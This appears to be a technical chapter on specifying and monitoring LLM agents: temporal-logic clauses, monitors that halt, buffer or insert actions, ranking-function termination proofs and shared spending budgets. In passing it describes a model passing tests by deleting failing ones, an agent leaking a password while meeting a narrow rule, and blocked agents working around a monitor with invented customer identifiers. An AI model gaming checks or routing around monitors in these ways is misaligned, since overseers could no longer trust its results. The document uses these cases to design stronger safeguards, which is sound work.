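Nobody can look up whether a bug is fixable, the way an airline can look up the age of a booking, but the repair agent's specification can still tie every ending to facts the scaffold can check. The clauses below apply to every run, and *ended* again means "Solved or GaveUp or Stopped".

| Clause | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The run ends | F *ended* | liveness |
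| 2. A run has at most one end label, and the label never changes | G (Solved → G (Solved and not GaveUp and not Stopped)), and likewise for the other two labels | safety |
| 3. The agent reports Solved only if the tests pass | G (Solved → suite passes and tests intact) | safety |
| 4. The agent gives up only with grounds | G (GaveUp → grounds) | safety |
| 5. The scaffold cuts a run off only for a stated reason | G (Stopped → turn limit reached or user cancelled) | safety |
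| 6. The user learns how the run ended | G (*ended* → F report) | liveness |

"Tests intact" means that the test files are the same as at the start, apart from changes the user approved. "Grounds" means that the suite still fails and the scaffold has recorded either at least five different edits, each followed by a test run, or an error showing that a necessary file, service or permission is missing. "Report" means that the user receives the end label and the reason for it.

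Clause 3 mentions the test files because a suite also passes if the model deletes the failing tests. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) explains the general weakness, which is that a specification covers only the events in its vocabulary. In the paper's example, an agent reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply. This run satisfies a rule that covers only reading and replying. One defence is to forbid everything that the specification does not explicitly allow. For the repair agent, that could mean allowing edits only to named source files.

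Clause 5 also needs a number, such as a limit of thirty turns. Otherwise, a scaffold with a limit of zero turns would satisfy it by ending every run immediately.

The clauses must also be compatible with one another. Suppose the model replies on turn two that it gives up. Clause 4 forbids GaveUp then, so the scaffold sends the model back to work. If the model gave up again on every turn without making an edit, clause 4 would keep the run open forever, which would violate clause 1. The turn limit prevents this by ending the run as Stopped on turn thirty, which clause 5 permits. The run can therefore end in a permitted way whatever the model replies, provided that each model call and tool call returns.

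None of the six clauses requires the model to make a successful repair. A model could make five useless edits, test each one and give up, and the run would still satisfy all six. A seventh clause, F Solved, would exclude such runs, but no scaffold can guarantee it. The developer can still count how often runs end as Solved, and clauses 2 and 3 make that count trustworthy.

### Agents that should never finish

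Some agents fail if they terminate. Suppose the owner of the repository sets up a second agent to watch it and raise an alert whenever the test suite breaks. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts two kinds of correctness. Functional correctness relates a program's outputs to its inputs and is judged when the program terminates. Behavioural correctness concerns what a system does over time, and the paper argues that it should be the default for agents. Temporal logic suits the watching agent because temporal formulas already apply to infinite runs.

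The central requirement is repeated progress, written GF check. It means that at every point in the run another check is still to come, so the agent checks infinitely often. F check alone would be far too weak, because a single check on the first day would satisfy it. A fuller specification for the watching agent is:

- G (not *ended*): the service never ends (safety);
- GF check: it keeps checking (liveness);
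- G (check starts → F check ends): every individual check finishes (liveness);
- G (breakage seen → F alert): every breakage it sees leads to an alert (liveness);
- G (alert → breakage seen): it raises no false alarms (safety).

The first line requires that the service never terminate, while the third requires that each check terminate, because a check that never ended would stall the service. A developer can treat each check as a separate run with its own end label and turn limit. The last line is necessary because an agent could satisfy the fourth by raising an alert every minute.

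GF check requires the agent to check infinitely often, but it doesn't limit the time between checks. An agent that waited one hour before its second check, then two hours, then four, doubling the wait each time, would satisfy the formula and still be useless within a month. In practice the owner would ask for a bounded response, such as a check every ten minutes.

Repeated progress also does not guarantee a reply to every request. If a support agent always takes the newest request first and new ones keep arriving, it replies infinitely often, so GF Resp holds, but an old request may wait forever. The numbered version of the response property excludes this case.

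### How often researchers specify liveness

The survey by Dantas and colleagues does not count liveness requirements separately from safety requirements. Its formal definition calls the object of verification a "plan safety property", but any temporal formula over a finite plan qualifies, so "the agent eventually replies" could carry the same label as "the agent never deletes a file". The survey instead measures completion with the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating the stated property.

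In one study that the survey covers, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents built on two small open-weight models, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, they tried others, often with invented customer identifiers, and got stuck in a loop of failed attempts. No other group has reproduced these exact figures. Still, the study illustrates how a system can enforce prohibitions well without completing its tasks.

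Other recent papers suggest that safety gets more attention than liveness. Most of the example specifications that Barke and Murali list restrict what an agent may do, through permissions, ordering rules and spending limits. One exception is the rule that an agent must later release any resource it acquires. *AgentVerify* (2026) offers 23 temporal-logic templates for agents. It prints ten and describes one of those, that every request to a tool server gets a response, as a liveness guarantee. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that checks agents against their written instructions, expresses requirements as safety properties, and *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) leaves liveness to a follow-up paper. Allegrini and colleagues are unusual in that response properties make up half of their list. These few papers are not a representative sample, however.

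One practical reason for the imbalance is that a finite record of a run can refute a safety requirement but not a liveness requirement. Another is that liveness can be harder to prove. *TLA-Verus* (2026) tested language models on writing proofs of temporal properties. In one set of tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 solved all ten safety tasks but only seven of the ten liveness tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra solved all ten safety tasks but only four liveness tasks. The strongest models tested, including Opus 5, solved all ten of both kinds, so this difficulty with proofs is disappearing.

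### Translating plain language into temporal logic

Few people who use agents can write temporal logic, so someone, or a language model, has to translate their requirements. Consider the instruction "The agent stops when the tests pass." It has at least three reasonable translations:

- G (suite passes → F *ended*): once the tests pass, the agent eventually stops;
- G (*ended* → suite passes): the agent never stops while the tests fail;
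- F (*ended* and suite passes): the agent does reach a stop with passing tests.

An agent that keeps editing forever without fixing anything satisfies the first two and violates the third. An agent that gives up while tests are failing satisfies the first if the tests never passed, but violates the other two. A syntax checker would accept all three because they are well-formed formulas.

In early measurements reported by Dantas and colleagues, leading models wrote syntactically correct temporal formulas more than 90% of the time, but in one evaluation only 44.4% of translations had the intended meaning. This rose to 86.11% when the user could resolve ambiguities interactively. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) similarly reports that GPT-4o, without worked examples, correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model had particular trouble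 with timing that the text only implied. In one case it left out the "if … then" that connected a condition to its consequence, and later steps built on the mistake.

Newer models do much better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested current models with a few examples and no special training, and they got perfect or nearly perfect scores on most of the benchmark. They succeeded most often when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and period in which it applied. Two requirements kept causing errors. The score, pass@k, measures how likely it is that at least one of k attempts is correct, so a developer who gets several different formulas still has to recognize the right one.

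A wrong translation is dangerous because the checks that follow may all succeed. If a tool proves that the agent satisfies the first reading of the stopping instruction when the user meant the third, the user receives a valid proof about an agent that may never finish. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. One way to catch the mistake is to show the user short sample runs, such as the agent that edits forever, and ask which are acceptable.

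Automatic filters help less. *AgentVerify* includes a generator that classifies requirements partly by keywords, such as "never" for prohibitions and "eventually" for liveness. It identified the right kind of requirement and subject area for 87% of 23 test requirements, but all of its formulas passed the validity checks. Those checks reject formulas whose trigger is literally "false", since such formulas are always true, but they can't reject a formula whose trigger never occurs in the system, because that depends on how the scaffold behaves.

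## Which requirements can a monitor enforce during a run?

A monitor is a program that watches a run and can intervene. For an agent, it usually sits in the scaffold, between the model's request for a tool and the tool. A monitor can easily refuse an edit to a file outside the repository. Enforcing "the agent eventually reports to its user" is much harder, because refusing a call doesn't produce a report. What a monitor can enforce depends on whether it can only stop the run, or can also hold actions back and take actions of its own.

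### Monitors that can only stop the run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked what a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps so far and can only halt the program. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor can enforce a requirement only under three conditions:

1. The requirement judges each run separately. The monitor sees one run, so it cannot enforce "nine runs in ten end as Solved".
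2. If a finite beginning is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it. The run might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let an unacceptable beginning pass in the hope that later steps will put it right.
3. Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after finitely many steps. Otherwise there is no step at which the monitor could halt it.

Any requirement that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt enforces only safety properties.

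A monitor that can only halt a run or let it continue cannot enforce the requirement "the repair agent eventually reports". If ten turns have passed without a report, the requirement has not yet been violated, because the agent might still report on turn eleven. Halting the run would prevent that. The same is true after every later turn, so there is never a right moment to halt. But a monitor that never halts allows a run that goes on forever without a report.

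Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can forbid the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing. In the same way, a scaffold can refuse every tool call except the one that sends a report, but the model may never make that call.

There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce by halting the program. One is "nobody waits more than sixty seconds for a resource", because time keeps passing after the program halts. A monitor can enforce a limit of sixty execution steps, because a halted program takes no further steps. That limit helps an agent's user very little, since a halted agent still has not replied. Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step, has enough memory and is protected from tampering by the program it watches.

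### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors called edit automata, which can also suppress an action that the program attempts and insert one that it did not attempt. They say a monitor must be sound, meaning that the run the outside world sees always satisfies the requirement. It must also be transparent, meaning that it leaves a run unchanged if the run already satisfies the requirement.

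Edit automata can enforce some requirements beyond safety by buffering actions, a method databases also use. The monitor makes the program's actions appear to take effect, but holds them in a buffer until the sequence as a whole is acceptable. For example, to enforce "every edit is eventually followed by a test run", the scaffold can let the repair agent work on a private copy of the repository, where its edits take effect immediately. Each time the agent runs the tests, the scaffold copies the edits into the real repository. If the agent never runs the tests again, its remaining edits never reach the real repository, so the requirement still holds there.

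This method works for renewal properties. A requirement is a renewal property if an endless run satisfies it exactly when the run keeps reaching points where it could stop and still satisfy the requirement. In the example, these are the points where no edit is waiting for a test. Ligatti and colleagues showed that all safety properties are renewal properties, as are some liveness properties and some that are neither safety nor liveness properties.

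Termination is not a renewal property. A run that stops at any point has terminated, so every point is acceptable. An endless run therefore passes infinitely many acceptable points but still violates the requirement, and a monitor that releases actions at acceptable points would release all of it. To force termination, a monitor has to cut off some runs that would have ended on their own.

Overlapping obligations cause a different problem. Ligatti and colleagues use the requirement that a program eventually closes every resource it opens. A program with two resources can meet this requirement without ever having both closed at once, by always opening one before it closes the other. Similarly, an agent can always start a new subagent before the previous one reports. A monitor that held back the agent's actions until no subagent was outstanding would then hold them back forever.

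### What a scaffold can insert

Holding edits back protects the repository, but the user may still wait forever for a report. To prevent this, the scaffold must be able to insert its own actions. For example, after 40 turns without a report, it could send "no result, stopped after 40 turns" and end the run. The user then always gets an answer, whatever the model does, provided that each turn finishes and the message can reach the user.

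This monitor is sound but not transparent, because it also cuts off an agent that would have answered on turn forty-one. It enforces a stronger requirement, "the user gets an answer within forty turns", which implies "the user eventually gets an answer".

A scaffold can insert only actions it knows how to perform. Ligatti and colleagues mention actions that need a secret key the monitor lacks. They also point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email if the program needs the recipient's reply to continue. Basin and co-authors (2012) refined Schneider's setting, and their later work separates actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) extends this to four kinds of action. The examples below apply this scheme to the repair agent.

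| Kind of action | Can the scaffold block it? | Can the scaffold perform it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | running the tests, sending a final message, restoring the original files |
| Suppressible | yes | no | an edit that fixes the bug |
| Insertable | no | yes | a delay: the scaffold can add one, but cannot remove one that a tool causes |
| Observable | no | no | the passing of time, a crash of the model provider's server |

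The scaffold can block a correct repair, but it cannot insert one because it has no way to determine which edit would fix the bug. It therefore cannot guarantee F Solved, only that every run ends with a message, a test result and either a passing suite or the original files.

In other fields, a monitor can sometimes supply the correct action itself. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) put monitors in front of the small computers that run industrial machinery. If malware keeps a controller from sending a correct command, the monitor sends one in its place. They tested the design on a simulated water-treatment plant with five kinds of malware. The monitor can replace missing commands because the engineers wrote down in advance which commands are correct at each stage, but nobody has such a list of correct edits for an unknown bug.

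Khoury and Hallé also show that without a strict transparency rule, which requires a monitor to preserve good runs, a monitor that suppresses every action enforces any requirement that an empty run satisfies. An agent scaffold could then meet its whole specification by blocking everything.

A monitor with limited memory can enforce even fewer requirements. Lanotte and colleagues cite a result about requirements that a finite automaton can describe. An edit automaton with finite memory can enforce such a requirement only if every cycle in the describing automaton passes through an acceptable state. This means there must be a maximum number of actions between one acceptable point and the next. "Every edit is eventually followed by a test run" fails this condition because the agent may take any number of actions before it tests, and the monitor would have to store them all. Requiring the test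 run within fifty actions after each edit would satisfy the condition.

### Satisfied, violated or not yet known

A monitor can also judge a run without changing it. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) calls this runtime verification, in contrast to runtime enforcement, where the monitor prevents the violation. In the usual scheme, which *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) credits to Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, the monitor gives one of three verdicts after each step. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies the requirement, "violated" if none does, and "not yet known" otherwise. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) writes the third verdict as a question mark.

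The table shows which final verdicts are possible while the run is still open. F≤k reply means that a reply comes within k steps.

| Requirement | Can the verdict become "satisfied"? | Can it become "violated"? |
|---|---|---|
| F report | yes, when the agent reports | no |
| G (no edit outside the repository) | no | yes, at the first such edit |
| G (request → F reply) | no | no |
| G (request → F≤k reply) | no | yes, when k steps have passed without a reply |

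A monitor can never give a final verdict on the third requirement. If a request is waiting, a reply could still come, so the monitor can't report a violation. If every request has its reply, a later request could still go unanswered, so the monitor can't report that the requirement is satisfied either. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, notes that traditional monitors always return "inconclusive" for such properties and proposes replacing the verdict with a probability.

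One can watch this happen with a technique called progression, in which the monitor rewrites the formula after each step so that it states what the rest of the run must still do. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) uses it to monitor language models. The response formula changes as follows:

- at the start: G (request → F reply)
- after a request: F reply, and G (request → F reply)
- after any step without a reply: no change
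- after the reply: G (request → F reply)

The formula moves back and forth between these two forms and never reduces to "true" or "false". With a limit of three steps, a request instead leaves the duty "reply within 3". Each step without a reply lowers the number, to "within 2" and then "within 1", and the third such step turns the formula into "false". A scaffold can also put the leftover formula into the next prompt as a reminder of what the model must still do.

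Once a run ends, no continuation can change whether it satisfies a requirement. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore splits "not yet known" into two verdicts, one for runs that would satisfy the requirement if they stopped now and one for runs that would violate it. The current verdict becomes final when the run ends, so a run that ends with a request unanswered fails. This kind of monitor cannot detect a run that continues for ever without answering the request.

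### Adding a deadline

"Every request gets a reply within k steps" is a bounded-response property. Like the thirty-turn limit on a run, it is a safety property, because a later reply cannot undo a missed deadline. A monitor needs only a counter for each open request. The rule can also be written using only the past, as "at every step, no request made k steps ago is still unanswered". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, lists "a drift alarm fires within k steps" among the properties that can be stated in past-time logic.

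To enforce a deadline of k steps, the scaffold must send its own fallback message no later than step k, because a "violated" verdict at that step comes too late. For a deadline in seconds, the scaffold must also be able to send the message while a model call or tool call is still running. A monitor that runs only at the end of a turn could miss the deadline if a call stalls.

The deadline stops some runs that would have succeeded. Suppose the repair agent, without a limit, would solve five tasks on turns 6, 11, 19, 34 and 52. A limit of forty turns loses the last repair. A limit of sixty keeps all five, but lets a hopeless run continue for twenty more turns. For any limit k, some possible run replies on step k + 1, which satisfies "eventually" but misses the deadline. No value of k is logically better than another, so the developer has to choose one based on records of earlier runs, the price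 of a turn and how long the user will wait. Setting a limit in seconds means deciding how slow a working agent may be.

### Agent monitors from 2025 and 2026

Several recent agent monitors check an action against what has already happened. According to Xiao and colleagues, Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), checks its temporal rules against the run so far at each tool call. TemporalGuard, which the *SoK* survey describes, checks a model's conversations against safety rules about the past. Xiao and colleagues note that a rule in a third system, FORGE, can require an earlier condition but not a follow-up action. TemporalGuard and FORGE are well suited to a rule such as "no refund without an earlier approval" but not to "every refund eventually gets a confirmation."

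Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, restricts rules to the past for another reason. When several agents exchange messages, each has only the information that has reached it. In the main example, an agent may merge a code change only if it has learned that the tests passed and has not learned of a later failure. A failure report still in transit does not block the merge. Bollig proved in Lean, a computer proof checker, that the monitor computes each rule correctly. The language has no operator for the future, so a rule cannot require a test result to arrive. A developer could imitate a deadline by counting back k events, but an agent evaluates its rule only when it reaches a branch or a loop decision, which a stalled agent never does.

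Two systems let developers write rules about the future. The policy language of *VIGIL* can require a response at some later point or within the next ℓ events. VIGIL blocks a forbidden call immediately, but it checks outstanding obligations only when the run ends, so it can report a missing response but not prevent the omission.

ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, goes further because it can limit the number of calls or tokens and require that the agent's next action be a particular tool call. It tells the agent which call is required and rejects any other. If a requirement has no deadline, it stays pending until the end of the session, when ContrAgent reminds the agent and marks the rule as failed if the agent still hasn't met it. ContrAgent can't force the agent to act, so if the agent ends the session without making a required call, the monitor can only record the failure.

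Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 280 customer-service tasks in seven domains where written procedures allow some requests and forbid others. The monitor raised correct blocking of forbidden tasks from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks barely changed, at 91% without the monitor and 90% with it. In the healthcare domain, however, success fell from 90% to 83%. The agent there received a message explaining the block and could have tried again, but did not.

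A safety monitor can also cause a liveness failure. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitor for the rule "the agent never makes an unapproved request". If the agent makes one, the scaffold blocks it, but the attempt remains in the history and the monitor stays in its "violated" state. A scaffold that blocks whenever the monitor reports a violation will then reject every later request, including approved ones. Ferrando's remedy is to judge each request against only the actions that took effect, so the scaffold can refuse one request and accept the next.

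Developers face a similar choice with inconclusive verdicts. In Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, they can allow or block a call when a required monitor gives no usable verdict. Blocking is the cautious setting for a safety rule, but the verdict for G (request → F reply) is always inconclusive, so blocking would stop every call that the rule covers, possibly including the one that sends the reply. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a more useful response, in which the monitor adds one to a watchdog counter after each inconclusive verdict. Limiting the counter turns an unbounded requirement into a bounded one. However, the counter rises only when the agent produces an event, so it can't detect that the agent has stalled.

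Even a correct deadline rule depends on what the monitor receives. Ferrando points out that a bound of six observations counts only the events that remain after filtering. If a developer filters out half of the events to save work, a six-step deadline lasts about twelve steps of the real run. Deadlines in seconds need timestamps, which many records lack. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed runs from three public collections through an established monitor for timed rules. The recorded runs never contained timestamps and rarely contained approvals, so rules about an agent's history could check only for risky types of action.

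## Does a limit on steps or spending guarantee that an agent stops?

A limit on turns guarantees that an agent stops if every call returns, the scaffold checks the limit on every path through its loop, and nothing resets the count. For a spending limit, every turn must also cost money. Neither guarantee depends on what the model replies. In practice, limits often fail because the scaffold applies them to each helper separately or counts only the money it has already spent.

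### Why no general test exists

Work that Alan Turing published in 1936 and 1937 implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Computer scientists therefore call termination undecidable. To see why, suppose that a checker H were always right. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H outputs "D stops", and stops if H outputs "D never stops". H would be wrong in both cases, so no such checker exists.

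This rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove that a particular loop ends. A practical tool can also answer "unknown". Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, had a language model suggest termination arguments for 358 C programs that do stop, and a separate verifier confirmed arguments for 333 of them. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* describes a similar system, in which the model guesses how many times a loop can run. That system proved termination for 152 of 171 programs. A bad guess wastes time in these systems, but it can't produce a false proof, because the verifier rejects it.

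Undecidability affects an agent mainly through its tools. The repair agent can write and run any program, and no scaffold can always determine in advance whether that program will finish. If the scaffold can kill the program after ten minutes, it doesn't need to determine this. Similarly, if it limits the number of turns, it doesn't need to predict when the model will stop requesting tools.

### Ranking functions

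Turing also described how to prove that a particular program ends, in a talk dated 24 June 1949 (Turing Archive, *AMT/B/8*). Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces the text. Turing wanted the programmer to name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops, so that a checker only has to confirm that each step lowers it.

Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, stated the method in general form. It requires a set of values whose order is well-founded, meaning that no sequence of values can decrease forever. The natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … meet this requirement, but the positive fractions don't, because the sequence 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … decreases forever.

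A ranking function ρ gives each state of the loop a value in a well-founded set, such that

ρ(s′) < ρ(s) for every step from a state s to a state s′.

If such a function exists, the loop ends. Suppose it ran forever through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …. The values ρ(s₀), ρ(s₁), ρ(s₂), … would have a smallest member, say ρ(sₘ). But the next step would give a smaller value, ρ(sₘ₊₁), which is a contradiction.

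The quantity may not be obvious from the code. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) gives the example of a function that stops if x is negative and otherwise calls itself with x + y and y − 1. Starting from x = 0 and y = 3, x climbs to 6 before it falls below zero. But the quantity (y + 1)² + 2x starts at 16 and falls by exactly 1 at every call, and it can't be negative while x is at least zero.

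### A turn counter as a ranking function

For an agent with a limit of N turns that has taken t turns, the simplest ranking function is N − t. Each turn lowers it by one, and the scaffold continues only while it is above zero. The model's reply doesn't appear in the formula, so the proof holds whether the model is competent, confused or controlled by an attacker. The developer only has to inspect one pass through the loop because, as Floyd pointed out in 1967, arguments about single steps can prove a fact about the whole program.

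The proof rests on three assumptions, and each can fail in a real scaffold.

- **Every call returns.** If a model call or tool call hangs, the turn never ends and the counter never moves. The scaffold needs a clock as well.
- **The scaffold checks the counter on every path.** Many scaffolds have a side path for malformed tool calls, which sends an error message back to the model and asks again. If this path skips the counter, a model that always sends malformed calls keeps the loop going forever. Putting the count inside the one function that calls the model closes all such gaps.
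- **Nothing resets the counter or raises the limit.** A restart after a crash may set the count back to zero, and so may a supervisor that starts a fresh run when the old one reaches its limit. The count should be part of the saved state of the run, in a place the agent's tools cannot edit.

Some agents stop only because of an accidental limit that a later feature removes. Medley and Manolios saw an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, get stuck while looking for a ranking function. It tried the same formula with the constant 3121, then 3122, then 3123, until it filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The space left in the window is a ranking function, since every new token reduces it. A scaffold that compacts the context when it gets full frees up space again, so the same behaviour could continue forever.

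Money works as a ranking function only if each turn has a minimum price. With a budget of $10 and a minimum of one cent a turn, an agent can take at most 1,000 turns. But a model provider may charge nothing for a request it rejects. A scaffold that keeps resending such a request will never use up its budget, so it needs a turn limit too.

### Nested loops and the replan problem

Many scaffolds have one loop inside another. Suppose the repair agent writes a plan of 20 items and gets 5 attempts at each. The number of attempts left is not a ranking function, because it resets to 5 whenever the agent moves to the next item.

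Floyd's solution is to order pairs of numbers lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. Let p be the number of items after the current one and a the number of attempts left on the current one. A pair (p, a) is smaller than another if its p is smaller, or if the p's are equal and its a is smaller. The pair decreases both when an attempt fails, for example from (19, 5) to (19, 4), and when the run moves to the next item, for example from (19, 0) to (18, 5). No sequence of pairs can decrease forever, because p never rises and so must eventually stay the same, after which a can fall only a finite number of times.

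Turing's routine of 1949 had this structure. It computed the factorial of n by repeated addition, with an inner loop counted by s and an outer loop counted by r. Besides the lexicographic version, Turing gave what he called a "less highbrow" one, the single number

2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k,

where k marks the position within the loop. The large weights ensure that one step of the outer loop outweighs any reset of the inner one. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, verifies the routine with a modern tool, Why3, and uses n − r for the outer loop. For the repair agent's plan, 6p + a is enough. It starts at 119 and falls by at least one at each step, which covers at most 100 attempts and 19 moves to a new item.

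Now suppose the developer adds a "replan" tool, which lets the model replace its plan with a new one of 20 items. A run at (3, 2) can then jump up to (19, 5), so the pair is no longer a ranking function. The model could alternate between making one attempt and replanning forever, without exceeding the developer's limits of 5 attempts per item and 20 items per plan.

Counting the replans as well fixes this. The number of replans left, r, goes in front of the other two numbers. Replanning lowers r, so the triple (r, p, a) falls even though p and a go back up. If the scaffold allows 4 replans, the run has at most 5 plans and 5 × 20 × 5 = 500 attempts.

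The triple guarantees termination even if the model can write plans of any length, because it still decreases at every step. But the number of steps then has no limit known in advance, since the model could write a plan with a million items. A user who pays for the run also needs either a maximum plan length or a single counter for all attempts.

### How separate limits multiply

Suppose a main agent works for up to 20 rounds and starts up to 3 subagents in each round. Each subagent gets 25 turns, and the scaffold makes up to 4 attempts at each model call in case the provider returns an error. The subagents can then make

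20 × 3 × 25 × 4 = 6,000 calls.

Each limit looks modest, and different people may have set them. If the library also tries each request up to three times without the scaffold's author knowing, the maximum rises to 18,000.

The total number of turns a per-agent limit allows also multiplies when subagents start their own subagents. If every agent starts 3 others, down to a depth of 4 below the first agent, the tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents, and a limit of 25 turns each allows 3,025 turns in total. A depth limit doesn't bound the total unless the scaffold also limits how many subagents each agent can start. Bubble, a platform for building apps, lets developers set a maximum depth for workflows that schedule other workflows and ends any workflow that goes deeper, but a workflow that schedules a thousand others directly would still be one level deep.

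Developers sometimes create helpers because the limit on a single run is too small. Cloudflare's *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (2026) explains that the company's system for long-running jobs used to allow 1,024 steps per workflow instance, so longer jobs needed recursive or child workflows. The default is now 10,000 steps, and developers can raise it to 25,000. Because the old limit applied to each instance, a job could take more than 1,024 steps in total by using more instances.

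Turns are also a poor measure of cost, because the model rereads the growing context on each one. Under the earlier formula, a run that starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per turn sends 10.4 million input tokens in 100 turns and 40.8 million in 200. Two separate runs of 100 turns would send 20.8 million, because the second run starts with a short context again. A 200-turn limit therefore allows very different bills depending on how the agent divides its work into runs.

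The same formula gives the number of turns a token budget allows. A budget of 10 million input tokens covers 98 turns. Doubling it to 20 million gives a stuck agent only 41 more, for a total of 139.

### A budget that many agents can share

A scaffold can avoid the multiplication by keeping one account for the whole tree of agents. Suppose the user is willing to spend B in total. The account records what the agents have spent and what the scaffold has reserved for calls still in progress. Each model call goes through three steps.

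1. The scaffold calculates the most the call could cost. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a call with 100,000 input tokens and a maximum reply of 8,000 tokens costs at most $0.20 + $0.08 = $0.28.
2. The scaffold starts the call only if *spent* + *reserved* + this maximum is no more than B. It then adds the maximum to *reserved*.
3. When the call ends, the scaffold removes the reservation and adds the actual cost to *spent*.

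With these rules, *spent* + *reserved* never exceeds B. The sum starts at zero. Step 2 raises it only when the result is within B, and step 3 can't raise it, because the actual cost is at most the amount reserved. Actual spending therefore stays within B, however many agents are running.

The rule works only if the scaffold knows the true maximum cost of each call, so it must set a maximum reply length, though that limit alone is a weak defence against runaway costs. The check and the reservation in step 2 must also be one indivisible operation. Otherwise two agents could both check the account before either reserves money, then both spend the same last dollar. If a call times out and the scaffold doesn't know what the provider charged, it should count the whole reservation as spent. Every paid action has to go through the account, including rented servers and paid web services.

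Reserving the maximum cost of each call limits how many calls can run at once. If each call could cost up to $0.40, a $10 budget allows only 25 at a time, even if a typical call costs $0.05. A developer can raise that number by lowering the maximum reply length.

If subagents share one account, a single wasteful subagent can spend the whole budget. The alternative is for the parent to divide the budget among them. For example, a parent with $10 might give $2 to each of three subagents and keep $4. The scaffold immediately subtracts the $6 from the parent's balance, and each subagent can divide its $2 among its own helpers in the same way. If a subagent finishes after spending $0.80, the other $1.20 goes back to the parent. Transfers only move money within the tree, so total spending never exceeds $10, however many agents there are and however deeply they are nested.

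Refunds complicate the proof of termination. A parent's balance rises when a subagent refunds unspent money, so the balance is not a ranking function. The unspent total across the whole tree never rises, but it doesn't fall when a parent starts a subagent that does nothing and refunds everything. A scaffold whose ordinary code does this in a loop could run forever without spending anything. Charging a small fixed amount for each new subagent prevents this, because the unspent total, counted in whole cents or tokens, then falls with every paid call and every new subagent.

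### Checking after the money is gone

Many budgets only compare the limit with past usage and reserve nothing for the next call. A tutorial from freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, builds an agent loop with a limit of 15,000 tokens. It rightly tells readers to check the limit before each model call rather than after, but the check counts only tokens already used. After using 14,900 tokens, the loop can still start another call, and if that call takes 12,000 tokens, the run ends at 26,900.

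A single agent can exceed its spending limit by at most the cost of one call, but agents running in parallel can exceed a shared limit by up to the total cost of all calls in flight. Suppose 50 subagents share a $10 limit and have spent $9.90. If all 50 check the account, find $0.10 left and each start a $0.40 call, the calls add $20 and the final bill is $29.90.

An agent can overshoot a spending limit by more when the limit relies on late cost figures. A limit that relies on a provider's billing page is therefore better suited to detecting overspending than to preventing it. The financial company's agent that made over 15,000 calls in under an hour spent more than $800 a minute on average. If a spending limit had relied on figures that were ten minutes old, the agent could have spent another $8,000 before the limit took effect.

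### What current frameworks count

Agent frameworks come with limits, but the limits count different things. The table compares four common frameworks and the kit for building on Claude Code. The rows for CrewAI and AutoGen describe their documentation as of 2025. Microsoft has since replaced AutoGen with its Agent Framework.

| Framework | What the limit counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
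|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | super-steps of the program's graph | 25 | the run fails with an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | turns in one run | 10 | an exception, or a final answer that the developer prepared |
| Claude Code kit | turns with tool calls, and separately dollars | no limit | the run ends with a label that names the limit |
| AutoGen | messages, tokens or seconds, as the developer chooses | no limit | the team of agents stops and returns its messages so far |
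| CrewAI | one agent's iterations on a task | 20 | the agent has to give its best answer |

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, treats an agent as a graph of functions. A super-step is one pass over this graph, and LangChain explains that functions running in parallel share one. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* (nirgi), a developer asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had not exceeded a limit of 50. Another user worked out from the source code that all the tool calls following one model reply share a single super-step, so the run used only about 35 super-steps.

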